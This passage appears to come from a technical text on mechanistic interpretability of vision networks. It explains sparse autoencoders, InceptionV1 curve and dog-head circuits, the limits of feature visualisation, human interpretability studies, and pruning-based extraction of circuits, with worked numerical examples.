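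A layer with two neurons and three features is enough to show the steps. Let the directions be (0.8, 0.6) for cat faces, (0.8, −0.6) for car fronts and (0, 1) for grass, let the encoder use the same three directions, and let the offset be zero. The first neuron is polysemantic, because cats and cars both push it up. A photograph of a cat produces $x$ = (1.9, 0.8):

| Feature | Raw score | After TopK with $k = 1$ |
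| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat face | 0.8 × 1.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Car front | 0.8 × 1.9 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.04 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.8 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2), which leaves an error of (0.3, −0.4). The car score of 1.04 is interference from the cat, and TopK removes it. With $k = 2$, TopK would have kept it, and the analyst would have found a car feature active on a photograph without a car.

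To compare layers, the 2025 study of vision transformers reports the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2} = \frac{0.25}{4.25} \approx 0.06 \text{ in the example.}$$

The researchers accepted autoencoders with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) below 0.15. Deeper layers generally needed more features, or more of them active at once, to reach that level, though the last two layers needed fewer. The features can therefore leave out up to 15% of the signal, which later layers may still use.

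Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}\rVert^2, \qquad \epsilon = x - \hat{x}.$$

The second term is for dead features, which never enter the top $k$ and so would not otherwise improve. It trains them to produce $\hat{\epsilon}$, an estimate of the error that the active features leave. In the study, this term had a small weight, $\alpha = 1/32$. No term rewards features that people can understand. Researchers expect understandable features anyway because, if a network builds its activations from a few meaningful directions at a time, those directions should give the best sparse description.

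### The missing curve detectors

InceptionV1 was a good network for testing that expectation because researchers had already studied its neurons closely. Its best-known neurons detect curves, each at its own angle. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's five early layers. These were an older type that uses a penalty proportional to the total feature activation (the L1 penalty) instead of a fixed $k$. Most positions in a photograph activate the network only weakly, so Gorton sampled strongly activated positions more often. The training used 5 billion activations.

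When Gorton showed the network drawings of curves with many angles and radii, some features matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles that no single neuron covered. The network represented those curves across several neurons, so searching one neuron at a time could not find them.

The autoencoders also split neurons with mixed meanings into separate features. One neuron that responded to curves at two very different angles divided mainly into three features: one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton then trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. The double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew, which suggests that the double-curve feature was a flaw of the autoencoder. The change also shows that the features depend partly on the penalty the analyst chooses. Gorton presented these results as examples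 of what seemed to be a wider trend and did not count how often the method succeeds.

### 6,600 features in three vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* did count. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of a supervised ViT-Base, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions.

They first compared features with neurons. For each layer, they drew 640 visualisations at random from both kinds and rated each as interpretable (1), maybe (0.5) or not (0), without knowing which kind it showed. Since specialists might be too generous, 16 students with no background in the field did the same task for about two hours each. Both groups rated the features clearly higher than the neurons in every layer.

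Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those near either end. Some responded to the space between two objects or to vanishing points, and recognising such patterns took considerable effort. The visualisation also mattered, because early features often fire on a single patch of a photograph, and the photograph gives little idea of what the feature detects unless that patch is marked.

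The researchers then annotated 200 features for each layer they analysed, about 6,600 in all, and cross-checked one another's descriptions. Early features mostly responded to colours and lines, and later ones to objects and their parts, as in convolutional networks. One layer-5 feature responded to the foreheads of many different animals. But the early features also depended on how the transformer divides the image into patches. A layer-0 feature for L-shaped corners fired when the corner lay neatly within the patch grid, but not when the grid split the same corner between patches. A convolution has no such patch boundaries because it slides its kernel over the image.

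The researchers also found curve detectors here. They drew curves of different angles and curvatures inside the patches and recorded each feature's highest activation at each angle. Every curve detector in the second layer had its own preferred angle, and together these angles covered the full circle.

Other features tracked position, whatever the picture showed. To find them automatically, the researchers computed how much a feature's firing depends on the patch:

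$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[ r_p \log\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of patches, $r_p$ is how often the feature is active at patch $p$, and $r$ is its average over all patches. A feature that fires equally often everywhere scores 0. One that always fires in the leftmost of 14 columns and nowhere else scores about 0.26, far above the study's threshold of 0.05. In early layers these features marked single rows, columns or patches, and in deeper layers they marked broader areas. Together they covered the whole image.

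### Putting a name to a unit

The usual way to name a unit is to look at the photographs that activate it most. This shows how the unit behaves on real images, but the evidence is only correlational. If the top photographs all show dogs on leashes, the unit may detect dogs or it may detect leashes. The top few photographs are also a tiny and extreme sample, so Gorton divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into ten equal intervals and sampled images from each.

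Synthetic images, like the drawn curves, let a researcher change one property at a time. Olah and colleagues also rotated photographs that activated one curve neuron and watched its activation fall as its neighbour's rose. Drawings can only test ideas someone already has, and they are harder to make for complex objects, though a 3D model can show a dog's head from every angle.

Optimised images, often called feature visualisations, need no such guess. A program starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Olah and colleagues value these images because everything in them is there to make the unit fire, which establishes a causal link. For the neuron that responds to cats and cars, the images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Optimised images tend to be harder to interpret in vision transformers, and the 6,600-feature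 study didn't use them.

A newer method changes a unit's activation instead of the image. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) feeds a blank white image to the vision encoder of a vision-language model, artificially activates one feature, and has the language model describe the result. Because the image is blank, no scenery can confuse the description.

### When optimised images mislead

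Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that an optimised image can have nothing to do with a unit's normal behaviour. They added a few units after InceptionV1's "feather" output, including a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during optimisation. On photographs, the added units passed on the feather signal, and during optimisation they passed on the signal of a donut unit. The new output still recognised feathers, but its optimised image showed a donut. Altering every output in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

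That requires deliberate tampering, but Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in the unaltered network, which is more worrying for circuit analysis. They compared the activations from each class's optimised image with those from photographs of the same class, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity within a class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored close to 0. The network therefore processes an optimised image of a cat largely differently from a photograph of one, and this processing is what a circuit analyst wants to trace. The test covered only last-layer units, so it provides little evidence about optimised images for an early curve detector. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

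They also proved that, for an arbitrary network, knowing which images produce a unit's highest and lowest activations guarantees no better prediction for a new image than guessing halfway between those two values. This is a worst case, and real units may be more predictable, but experiments are needed to find out how much more.

### Testing whether people understand the units

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the largest such experiment, with 767 units from nine networks and more than 130,000 responses. Participants saw some images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, compared with 50% for guessing, and less often when the examples were optimised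 images. No network was easier to understand than InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine, and using larger networks or training sets did not help.

The 80% comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were those with the most extreme activations in ImageNet. When the researchers used photographs with slightly less extreme activations, at the 99th percentile, performance dropped sharply with photographs as examples and came close to chance with optimised images. People had learned to recognise a unit's strongest responses but had learned little about its weaker ones, which later layers also receive.

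Even the easy scores were partly an artefact. Colin and colleagues repeated the task with images from the middle of the range in place of the strongly activating examples. These images reveal almost nothing, so participants should have been guessing, yet they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably because the weakly activating examples let them rule out an answer. The ResNet had the higher original score, 83% against 80%, but the transformer had the larger margin over its baseline, about 27 points against 23.

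In their replacement test, participants studied examples of a sparse feature and then either clicked where it would fire on a new photograph or described it in words, so there was no wrong option to rule out. They analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people, on features from the last layer of six vision transformers. DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, and SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from images and text.

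| | Supervised ViT-S | Supervised ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicking the right place (chance = 50) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four newer models scored below the supervised ViT-B. Part of the gap may come from the choice of features, since the researchers tested those that mattered most for ImageNet classes, which supervised networks learn directly. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, so people can feel they understand a feature when they don't. The blind ratings in the 6,600-feature study could be misleading in the same way, because they recorded whether a feature *seemed* interpretable.

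The strongest predictor of understanding was how compact a feature's active region is (rank correlation 0.91 with clicking accuracy), though this is based on only six models. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship among individual neurons and found none.

Human tests are expensive, so Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) automated one in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4×4 grid laid over an image. A language model names a feature based on the captions and the feature's activations, then uses the name and new captions to predict the activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though the autoencoders explained 89% to 99% of the variance, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee readable features.

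The TopK autoencoders did worst, at 0.16 or less. But they were barely sparse, with about 20% of their features active at once, compared with 0.5% in the work of Colin and colleagues. Captions also lose visual detail, which lowers the score of even a clear feature. The check against human judgement used only two features and 14 images, and gave a correlation of 0.62 with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. A high automatic score would not be conclusive either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such scores fail to separate trained language models from random ones.

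### Strong activation and importance

A unit can have the right name and still have little influence on the prediction. If a unit's activation is $a$ and the later layers multiply it by $w$ on the way to the zebra logit, it contributes $a \times w$. A unit with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.1 adds 0.5. A unit with an activation of 1 and a weight of 2 adds 2, as does a unit with an activation of −1 and a weight of −2. Ranking the three by activation would put the first unit at the top even though it contributes the least.

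In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that most naming methods make this mistake. They learn a linear map from a layer's activations into CLIP's embedding space. They train it to place each activation vector close to both CLIP's vector for the image and CLIP's text vector for the class the network predicted, so the map reflects the network's output as well as its input. To find units for "zebra", they apply the map to each unit's direction and pick the units whose mapped directions are closest to the text vector for "zebra".

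To test the choice of units, the researchers took the top five for each ImageNet class and either doubled their activations or set them to zero. If the units carry evidence for the class, doubling should raise accuracy and zeroing should lower it. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, compared with choosing units by activation alone.

| Network and unit | By activation: doubled / zeroed | By MICLIP: doubled / zeroed |
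| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, neurons | +2.27 / −8.98 | +5.32 / −17.24 |
| ResNet-50, features | +4.34 / −11.98 | +3.89 / −10.99 |
| ViT-B, neurons | −0.19 / −1.43 | +0.18 / −0.04 |
| ViT-B, features | +3.68 / −22.77 | +5.57 / −32.04 |
| CLIP, neurons | −8.05 / −23.30 | +1.10 / −1.50 |
| CLIP, features | +0.43 / −15.94 | +5.88 / −17.70 |

The CLIP neurons are the strongest evidence for the argument. The most active ones clearly matter, since zeroing them causes a 23-point drop, but doubling them also hurts performance, so they can't simply be evidence for the class. For sparse features, activation is a much better guide than the argument implies, and in ResNet-50 it slightly beats MICLIP. MICLIP also had the advantage of training on ImageNet classes. On texture classes it had not seen, its features did about as well as those of CLIP-Dissect, an older activation-based method (+2.00 and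 −4.98 points, against +1.84 and −5.04).

In the supervised transformer, the choice of unit mattered more than the choice of method. Zeroing five neurons per class reduced performance by at most 1.4 points under either method, while zeroing five sparse features reduced it by 23 or 32 points, depending on the method.

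## Reading a circuit from the weights of a convolutional network

A network's weights are fixed after training, so a connection read directly from them is the same for every photograph. Olah and colleagues traced circuits in InceptionV1 this way, using single channels as units and following the kernels from one layer to the next. These circuits usually explain the activation of one channel rather than a class score. The method doesn't need pairs of clean and corrupted images, but the analyst must know what each channel responds to.

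### From a table of weights to a diagram

The weights between two convolutional layers form a table with four dimensions: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Choosing one input channel and one output channel leaves a single kernel, which fits in a small coloured grid. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, describe how the InceptionV1 researchers turned these grids into circuit diagrams:

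1. Choose a unit in the later layer and work out what it responds to.
2. Find the channels in the earlier layer with the largest weights to that unit, and work out what they respond to as well.
3. Display the kernel from each of these channels as a grid, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones.
4. Read the grid position by position, treating positive weights as excitation and negative weights as inhibition.

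The second step matters because a grid of weights is hard to interpret without knowing what the two units it connects detect. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the example of a kernel between a unit for long-snouted dog heads facing right and a unit for a dog's head and neck together. The kernel has a patch of positive weights on one side, which makes anatomical sense once both units are identified, because the head unit excites the later unit only on the side of the neck where the head should be.

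The diagrams usually label a unit with its optimised image. Olah compares these images to variable names in a computer program and the weights to the program's instructions. An image is easier to remember than "4c:447", but it doesn't prove what the unit detects. An analyst who doubts the labels "window" and "wheel" on the inputs to a car detector can trace those units back too, as far as the pixels if necessary.

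### Multiplying through a bottleneck

Some of the kernels in these diagrams don't exist in the network as single grids. To save computation, parts of InceptionV1 first squeeze their input into a small number of channels with a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position separately. They then apply 3×3 or 5×5 kernels to the squeezed channels. These bottleneck channels are often polysemantic because so few of them carry so much information, so the researchers skip over them by multiplying the two sets of weights. If $B_{im}$ is the weight from input channel $i$ to bottleneck channel $m$, and $K_{mj}(u)$ is the kernel from there to output channel $j$, the expanded weight is

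$$\tilde{K}_{ij}(u) = \sum_m B_{im}\, K_{mj}(u).$$

Suppose channel $i$ feeds two bottleneck channels with weights 0.5 and −1, and these feed channel $j$ at some offset with weights 2 and 0.4. The expanded weight from $i$ to $j$ at that offset is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 0.4 = 0.6.

This product ignores the ReLU between the two convolutions. Suppose channel $i$ has an activation of 1, and the other channels and the biases are zero. The second bottleneck channel then receives −1 and outputs zero, so the actual effect on channel $j$ is 1.0. The expanded weight of 0.6 is correct only when other inputs keep both bottleneck channels above zero.

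Voss and colleagues also expand weights across several layers by computing gradients through a copy of the network in which linear steps replace the non-linear ones. This can reveal a simple pattern behind a complicated one. One unit in InceptionV1 gets its strongest inputs from five units that each distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that these inputs together make the unit respond when there is no colour at the centre of its field.

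But expansion can also hide a connection completely. InceptionV1 has "high-low frequency detectors", which respond to fine texture on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other, a common sign of an object in front of a blurred background. Boundary detectors in the next layer take input from detectors facing opposite ways. In a simplified version, unit A adds fine texture on the left and subtracts it on the right, unit B does the reverse, and the boundary detector adds A and B. The expanded weight from fine texture on the left is then 1 − 1 = 0, so texture there appears to have no effect. But when the ReLU is applied, texture on the left gives A = 1 and B = ReLU(−1) = 0, so the boundary detector receives 1.

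### Curves built from smaller curves

The curve circuit is the best-studied circuit in InceptionV1. An early layer called mixed3b contains ten curve detectors, each of which responds to curved lines and edges at a different angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer below.

The kernel from an early curve detector to a later one at the same angle has positive weights along an arc and zero or slightly negative weights around it. The early unit therefore excites the later one when it responds to a small piece of curve at any point along the arc. The kernel from an early detector for the opposite angle has negative weights along the same arc.

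Invented numbers show how the two kinds of weight work together. Let the arc have five positions, with a weight of +1 from the early detector at the same angle, −1 from the opposite one, and a bias of −3:

- A complete arc activates the matching detector at all five positions, and the output is ReLU(5 − 3) = 2.
- An arc with only three matching pieces gives ReLU(3 − 3) = 0.
- A wavy texture that activates the matching detector at five positions and the opposite one at three gives ReLU(5 − 3 − 3) = 0.

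Without the negative weights, the wavy texture would produce the same output as a real curve.

If the early and late detectors respond most strongly to slightly different angles, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two match better. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared four detectors 90 degrees apart and found that the arc of weights rotated with the detector's angle. They picked these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the weights of other detectors may look messier.

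### Seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors

A plausible diagram could still be a story that the researchers imposed on the weights. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that the units do detect curves:

1. Images optimised to activate the units reliably contain curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that activate a unit strongly contain curves at its preferred angle. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain flawed curves or curves at a slightly different angle.
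3. Drawn curves activate a unit only near its preferred angle, and neither straight lines nor sharp corners activate it strongly.
4. Rotating a photograph shifts the activation from one unit to the next, and together the units cover the full circle.
5. The weights into the units amount to a sensible method for detecting curves.
6. The later units that rely on the curve detectors are ones that should need curves, such as detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces.
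7. Weights that the researchers set by hand, following the same method, produce units that behave much like the originals.

The case rests on combining several kinds of evidence. Optimised images, photographs and drawings make up for one another's weaknesses. The weights add a different kind of evidence, because a second cause of firing would be visible there if it had large weights of its own. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause, but they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. They accept that a unit might occasionally fire for something else, and conclude only that any such stimulus must be rare or have a weak effect.

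None of the seven arguments is specific to curves, and the researchers also used them on high-low frequency detectors. This was a useful test because nobody had expected those units to exist. Drawings become laborious for higher-level units, but reading the weights takes no more effort than before, so the arguments from weights matter more in later layers.

The hand-written circuit is the most demanding of the seven tests. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small network from scratch using the ideas they had read from InceptionV1's weights. It had hundreds of neurons over five layers, according to Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, and a short Python program filled in the weights. If the researchers had understood the trained network's method, their units should respond to drawn curves as the trained units do. The responses approximately matched across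 a range of radii and angles.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) uses this study as an example of how scientists generally explain mechanisms. They break a system into parts, work out what each part does, and sometimes reassemble them in a working model. Rebuilding exposes gaps that a diagram can hide, because a program needs a value for every weight.

The match shows that the method is sufficient to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1's units get all their activity this way, since different weights can produce similar responses. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, calls the hand-written weights "hand-tuned", and the match would be less impressive if the researchers adjusted them until the responses agreed. The hand-written units also lack the trained units' tolerance for changes in colour and texture, which probably comes from some of the weights that the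 simple account leaves out.

### Left-facing and right-facing dog heads

The curve diagram covers two layers, while a higher-level circuit for dog heads spans four. In the dog-head circuit, Olah and colleagues found a structure that they hadn't expected training to produce. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. Both pathways excite the units at the end, so those units respond to a head facing either way. The network could instead have recognised a dog's head in any pose by adding up evidence for eyes, fur and a snout, wherever they appeared.

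In a simplified version of this inhibition, let $L$ and $R$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place. The left unit computes ReLU($L - R$), the right unit computes ReLU($R - L$), and the final unit adds the two to get $|L - R|$.

| Evidence | Left unit | Right unit | Final unit | A unit that only adds $L + R$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-facing head ($L = 1$, $R = 0$) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
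| Right-facing head ($L = 0$, $R = 1$) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jumble of parts ($L = 1$, $R = 1$) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The final unit responds to either pose but not to a mixture of the two, so the researchers compare the circuit to logical XOR ("one or the other, but not both"). A unit that only added its inputs would respond most strongly to the mixture.

The kernels show that position also matters. Where the two pathways meet, the area of positive weights extends from the centre in opposite directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so that the snout ends up in the same place. The two-pathway diagram is a simplification, because eyes, fur and snouts also influence the final units by more direct routes.

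Olah and colleagues planned a later article that would examine this circuit in depth and test it by editing the weights, but it isn't among the nine articles that Distill lists in the series. One line in the slides of *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* reports an edit in which the researchers removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector, and the network then misclassified animals facing right.

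This result matches the diagram's prediction and is evidence about the behaviour of the whole network, which the hand-written curve circuit can't provide. But the diagram also predicts that the network should still recognise animals facing left, and the slides don't show whether it did. If recognition worsened equally for animals facing either way, the edit would show only that the unit is important for animals. The slides also give no number of images or error rate, so the size of the effect is unknown.

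### A car detector that feeds dog units

The third circuit begins with an unusually clear unit, the detector for windows above wheels in the middle layer mixed4c. Voss and colleagues examined its weights by position instead of by channel. At each position in the kernel, they took the weights from all input channels together and generated an image that would activate that combination. The resulting grid of small pictures showed the car's layout. The method gives a quick overview of a unit, but it can blur together unrelated things that the unit responds to at the same position.

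In the next layer, the clear car signal disappears into other units. Olah and colleagues found that the car detector's strong connections lead to a number of units that mainly detect dogs. A later layer can still recover the car signal if cars and dogs seldom appear together. Suppose that a car adds 0.6 to each of three dog units, while a dog usually activates just one of them, at 1. A later car unit could compute ReLU(sum − 1):

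- For a car, the result is ReLU(1.8 − 1) = 0.8.
- For a dog, it is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.
- For two different dogs that activate two of the units, it is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, a false alarm.

The circuit is evidence about why polysemantic units exist. The network separates cars from dogs in one layer and combines them in the next, so a failure to separate them does not explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues concluded that superposition saves neurons for more important tasks.

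Reading circuits by eye also becomes difficult here, because the weights leaving these dog units are ambiguous. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, a 2025 study of the same network using sparse features, notes that polysemantic neurons limited the original circuit work in the later layers.

### Patterns that recur

The three circuits illustrate three patterns that Olah and colleagues call motifs, a term from biology for small arrangements that recur throughout a large network. They suspect that studying motifs may eventually matter more than studying individual circuits, because understanding one motif helps wherever it appears.

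**Rotated copies.** The curve detectors are copies of one another at different angles. The mathematical name for this property is equivariance:

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ is the list of the ten detectors' activations at one position, and $g$ is a rotation. Rotating the image around that position has the same effect as shifting the activations along the list. The weights have a matching symmetry. If $T$ rotates both units by the same amount, then

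$$W_{a \to b} \approx W_{T(a) \to T(b)},$$

apart from the rotation of the kernel itself. Only the angle between two detectors matters, so the 16 kernels between four early and four late curve detectors reduce to four patterns.

The copies can also differ in size, colour or direction. Mirrored pairs become common in the middle layers. For example, one unit responds to a person on the left of an animal and another to a person on the right. Circuits can create or remove such families. The network builds high-low frequency detectors from inputs with no preferred direction, and the weights rotate from one detector to the next. In a later circuit, it combines colour-contrast units facing in all directions into a unit that responds to one colour in the centre and another around it. The weights in this later circuit have the same pattern as those for the high-low frequency detectors, with inputs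 and outputs exchanged.

Olah and colleagues tested their account of these families by training a new network in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. If rotated families are a natural way to process images, this network should learn similar ones. It did learn similar families, including detectors for curves, boundaries and parted fur, although its accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found similar line-to-curve circuits in the vision transformers it examined.

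The symmetry is only approximate. Some families have gaps, and one unit may have a connection that the others in its family lack. An analyst who studied one member and assumed the rest were the same would miss these differences.

The dog-head circuit detects two cases separately and then combines them, a pattern called union over cases. Boundary detectors do something similar with texture on either side of an edge. Without the ReLU, the excitation and inhibition from the two cases would cancel, so an analyst who relies on expanded weights, which leave out the ReLU, is likely to miss the pattern.

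**Superposition.** The car circuit stores one clear feature across several units that mainly serve other roles. Unlike the other two patterns, superposition makes a network harder to read.

### What the diagrams leave out

A circuit diagram shows only the largest weights. In InceptionV1, the layer that feeds the curve detectors has 256 channels, so a unit with 5×5 kernels has 256 × 25 = 6,400 expanded weights. A diagram of ten kernels shows 250 of them. If those averaged 0.5 in magnitude and the other 6,150 averaged 0.02, the two groups would have nearly equal total magnitudes, 125 and 123. The small weights might mostly cancel, or they might add up to something important on certain images. Voss and colleagues say that they don't know how much the small weights matter, and that polysemantic neurons suggest they could matter a lot.

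Large weights can mislead too. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measured how much each connection in a one-layer transformer affected its predictions, and whether it made them better or worse. The largest direct weight from the word fragment "IN" increased the model's prediction of "utions" as the next fragment, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The researchers could remove the 70% of weights with the least effect with almost no harm to the model's predictions, but they had to measure effects on data to identify those weights.

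The result may not fully apply to InceptionV1, which has no residual stream that all of its connections must share. But its bottlenecks compress information in a similar way, and a large weight between two units that never fire together would have no effect there either. The weights alone don't show which units fire together, because that also depends on the images the network receives.

The examples also call for caution, because the researchers picked the clearest curve and colour units to explain their ideas. That is reasonable for teaching, but it doesn't show how often circuits are this tidy. According to Olah's slides, the team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with around 80% coverage in the early layers. Most of the gaps are therefore in the later layers, which are closest to the class scores.

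Even that took thousands of hours, on a network that is small by current standards. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) calls manual analysis of weights impractical for large models. Later researchers still read weights but use different units of analysis. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), for example, reads the connections between sparse features in vision transformers.

The most serious omission is a faithfulness score. For each diagram, the researchers could have set every weight outside it to zero, run the network on ordinary photographs, and compared the unit's activation with the original. A curve diagram that preserved 95% of the activation would deserve far more confidence than one that preserved 40%, but both would look equally convincing. The hand-written circuit comes closest to this test, but it compares a new set of weights with the old ones and doesn't measure what the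 drawn connections contribute in InceptionV1. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) later made this comparison routine with a method that automatically removes weights and measures how much of a unit's response remains.

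## Extracting the sparse subnetwork behind one unit

In *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez used a program to select the kernels for a circuit, then drew the diagram. The program keeps few kernels while changing one chosen unit's activations as little as possible.

### Scoring every kernel

Let $f(\theta; x)$ be the unit's activation on image $x$ when the network has all its kernels $\theta$. The goal is to find a reduced set $\bar\theta$ that minimises

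$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\, f(\theta; x_i) - f(\bar\theta; x_i) \,\big| \quad \text{with at most } \kappa \text{ kernels kept}, \qquad \bar\theta_j \in \{\theta_j, 0\}.$$

Under the last condition, each kernel either keeps its trained weights or is set to zero. Engineers who prune networks to save computation usually retrain the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones. Hamblin and colleagues ruled out retraining because they wanted the circuit already in the network, and retraining could create a new one.

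Nobody can try every subset. There are about 4 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 kernels from 12,864. The program therefore gives each kernel its own score and keeps the $\kappa$ highest. The score that worked best, ActGrad, multiplies activation by gradient:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h,w} \left|\, a_{hw}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{hw}} \,\right|.$$

Here $a_{hw}$ is the kernel's output at one position of an $H \times W$ map, before the next channel sums the outputs of all its kernels. The gradient measures how strongly the target unit responds to a small change in that output. The product estimates how much the unit would change if the output became zero, assuming the unit's response is linear over that range.

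The dog detector from earlier sections (weights 1.0 for ears, 1.5 for snouts and 0.1 for fur, bias −1, output 1.6) can serve as the target. Suppose four kernels one layer further back produce the ear, snout and fur activations of 1 each:

| Kernel | Output | Gradient of the dog detector | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointed outline → ear unit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nostrils → snout unit | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
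| Muzzle → snout unit | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Hair texture → fur unit | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The hair kernel has one of the two largest outputs but the lowest score, because it contributes only through the weak connection from fur to dog. Ranking by weight size can miss this.

The scores are exact here as long as the program removes only one kernel. If it removes the outline and nostril kernels together, the predicted loss is 1.9, but the detector's output can fall by only 1.6, to 0. FORCE, another score in the study, addresses this error by recomputing the estimates as the network shrinks, but it gave no clear advantage.

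### From 12,864 kernels to 13

Hamblin and colleagues tested the scores on four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18). They also tested a second AlexNet, fine-tuned with a penalty that pushes whole kernels towards zero, which lowered its accuracy from 56.6% to 53.0%. In each network they picked 60 random filters, each being the set of kernels that produces one channel, from the third convolutional layer onward so that each circuit would have some depth. They computed scores on 2,000 photographs, two per class, and cut each circuit to 13 sizes, from 99% down to 0.1% of the relevant kernels, meaning those with some path to the target. They measured success by the absolute value of the correlation between the original activations and the circuit's activations on the same photographs.

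The three gradient-based scores performed about equally well and beat a ranking by weight size in every network, even the AlexNet that training had already made sparse. This matters for the hand-read diagrams because the researchers drew them from the largest weights.

Filters vary widely in how well they tolerate heavy pruning. When Hamblin and colleagues extracted a circuit for all 896 filters in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, every filter in the sparsity-trained version kept a correlation above 0.99 when half of its kernels remained. With a fifth or less, the correlation stayed high for some filters and fell quickly for others. Very small circuits can also lack any unbroken path from the pixels to the target. In the sparsity-trained AlexNet, this happened to 6% of circuits with 1% of the kernels and 81% of those with 0.1%.

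Their showpiece, unit 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, is therefore an unusually favourable case. The unit has 12,864 kernels before it, and a circuit of just 13 gave highly correlated activations, so a single diagram can show the entire computation back to the pixels. The diagram's thickest edges amount to a check for a magenta dot in the middle right of the unit's field, which is much simpler than the unit's optimised image had suggested. Hamblin and colleagues generated new optimised images for the diagram from the circuit instead of the full network, so that the images would match the kernels shown.

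The correlation ignores changes of scale and offset, so a circuit can score highly without reproducing the unit's activations. If a unit's activations on three photographs are 0, 2 and 10, and the circuit returns 3.0, 3.2 and 4.0, the correlation is 1. But the next layer, whose weights suit the original range, would receive nearly the same signal from all three photographs. Because the measure takes the absolute value of the correlation, a circuit that returned 10, 8 and 0 would also score 1, even though it is most active where the unit is inactive. The sum of absolute differences, which was the stated goal, would be 10.2 for the first circuit and 26 for the second.

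Hamblin and colleagues point out that anyone can recover the original activations from perfectly correlated ones. Some offset is also expected, since setting a kernel to zero removes its usual contribution along with the part that varies between images. This defence is fair if the goal is to find which kernels carry the information, but it doesn't show that the circuit could replace the unit in the working network.

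### Terriers and metal cylinders

Because the scores depend on the images, the same method can extract a smaller "subcircuit" for a unit's response to one kind of image. Hamblin and colleagues used this to study a unit in the last convolutional layer of the sparsity-trained AlexNet. The unit is polysemantic, responding to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. It may detect a visual property that terriers and cylinders share but people overlook, or the network may recognise the two separately and combine them only at this unit.

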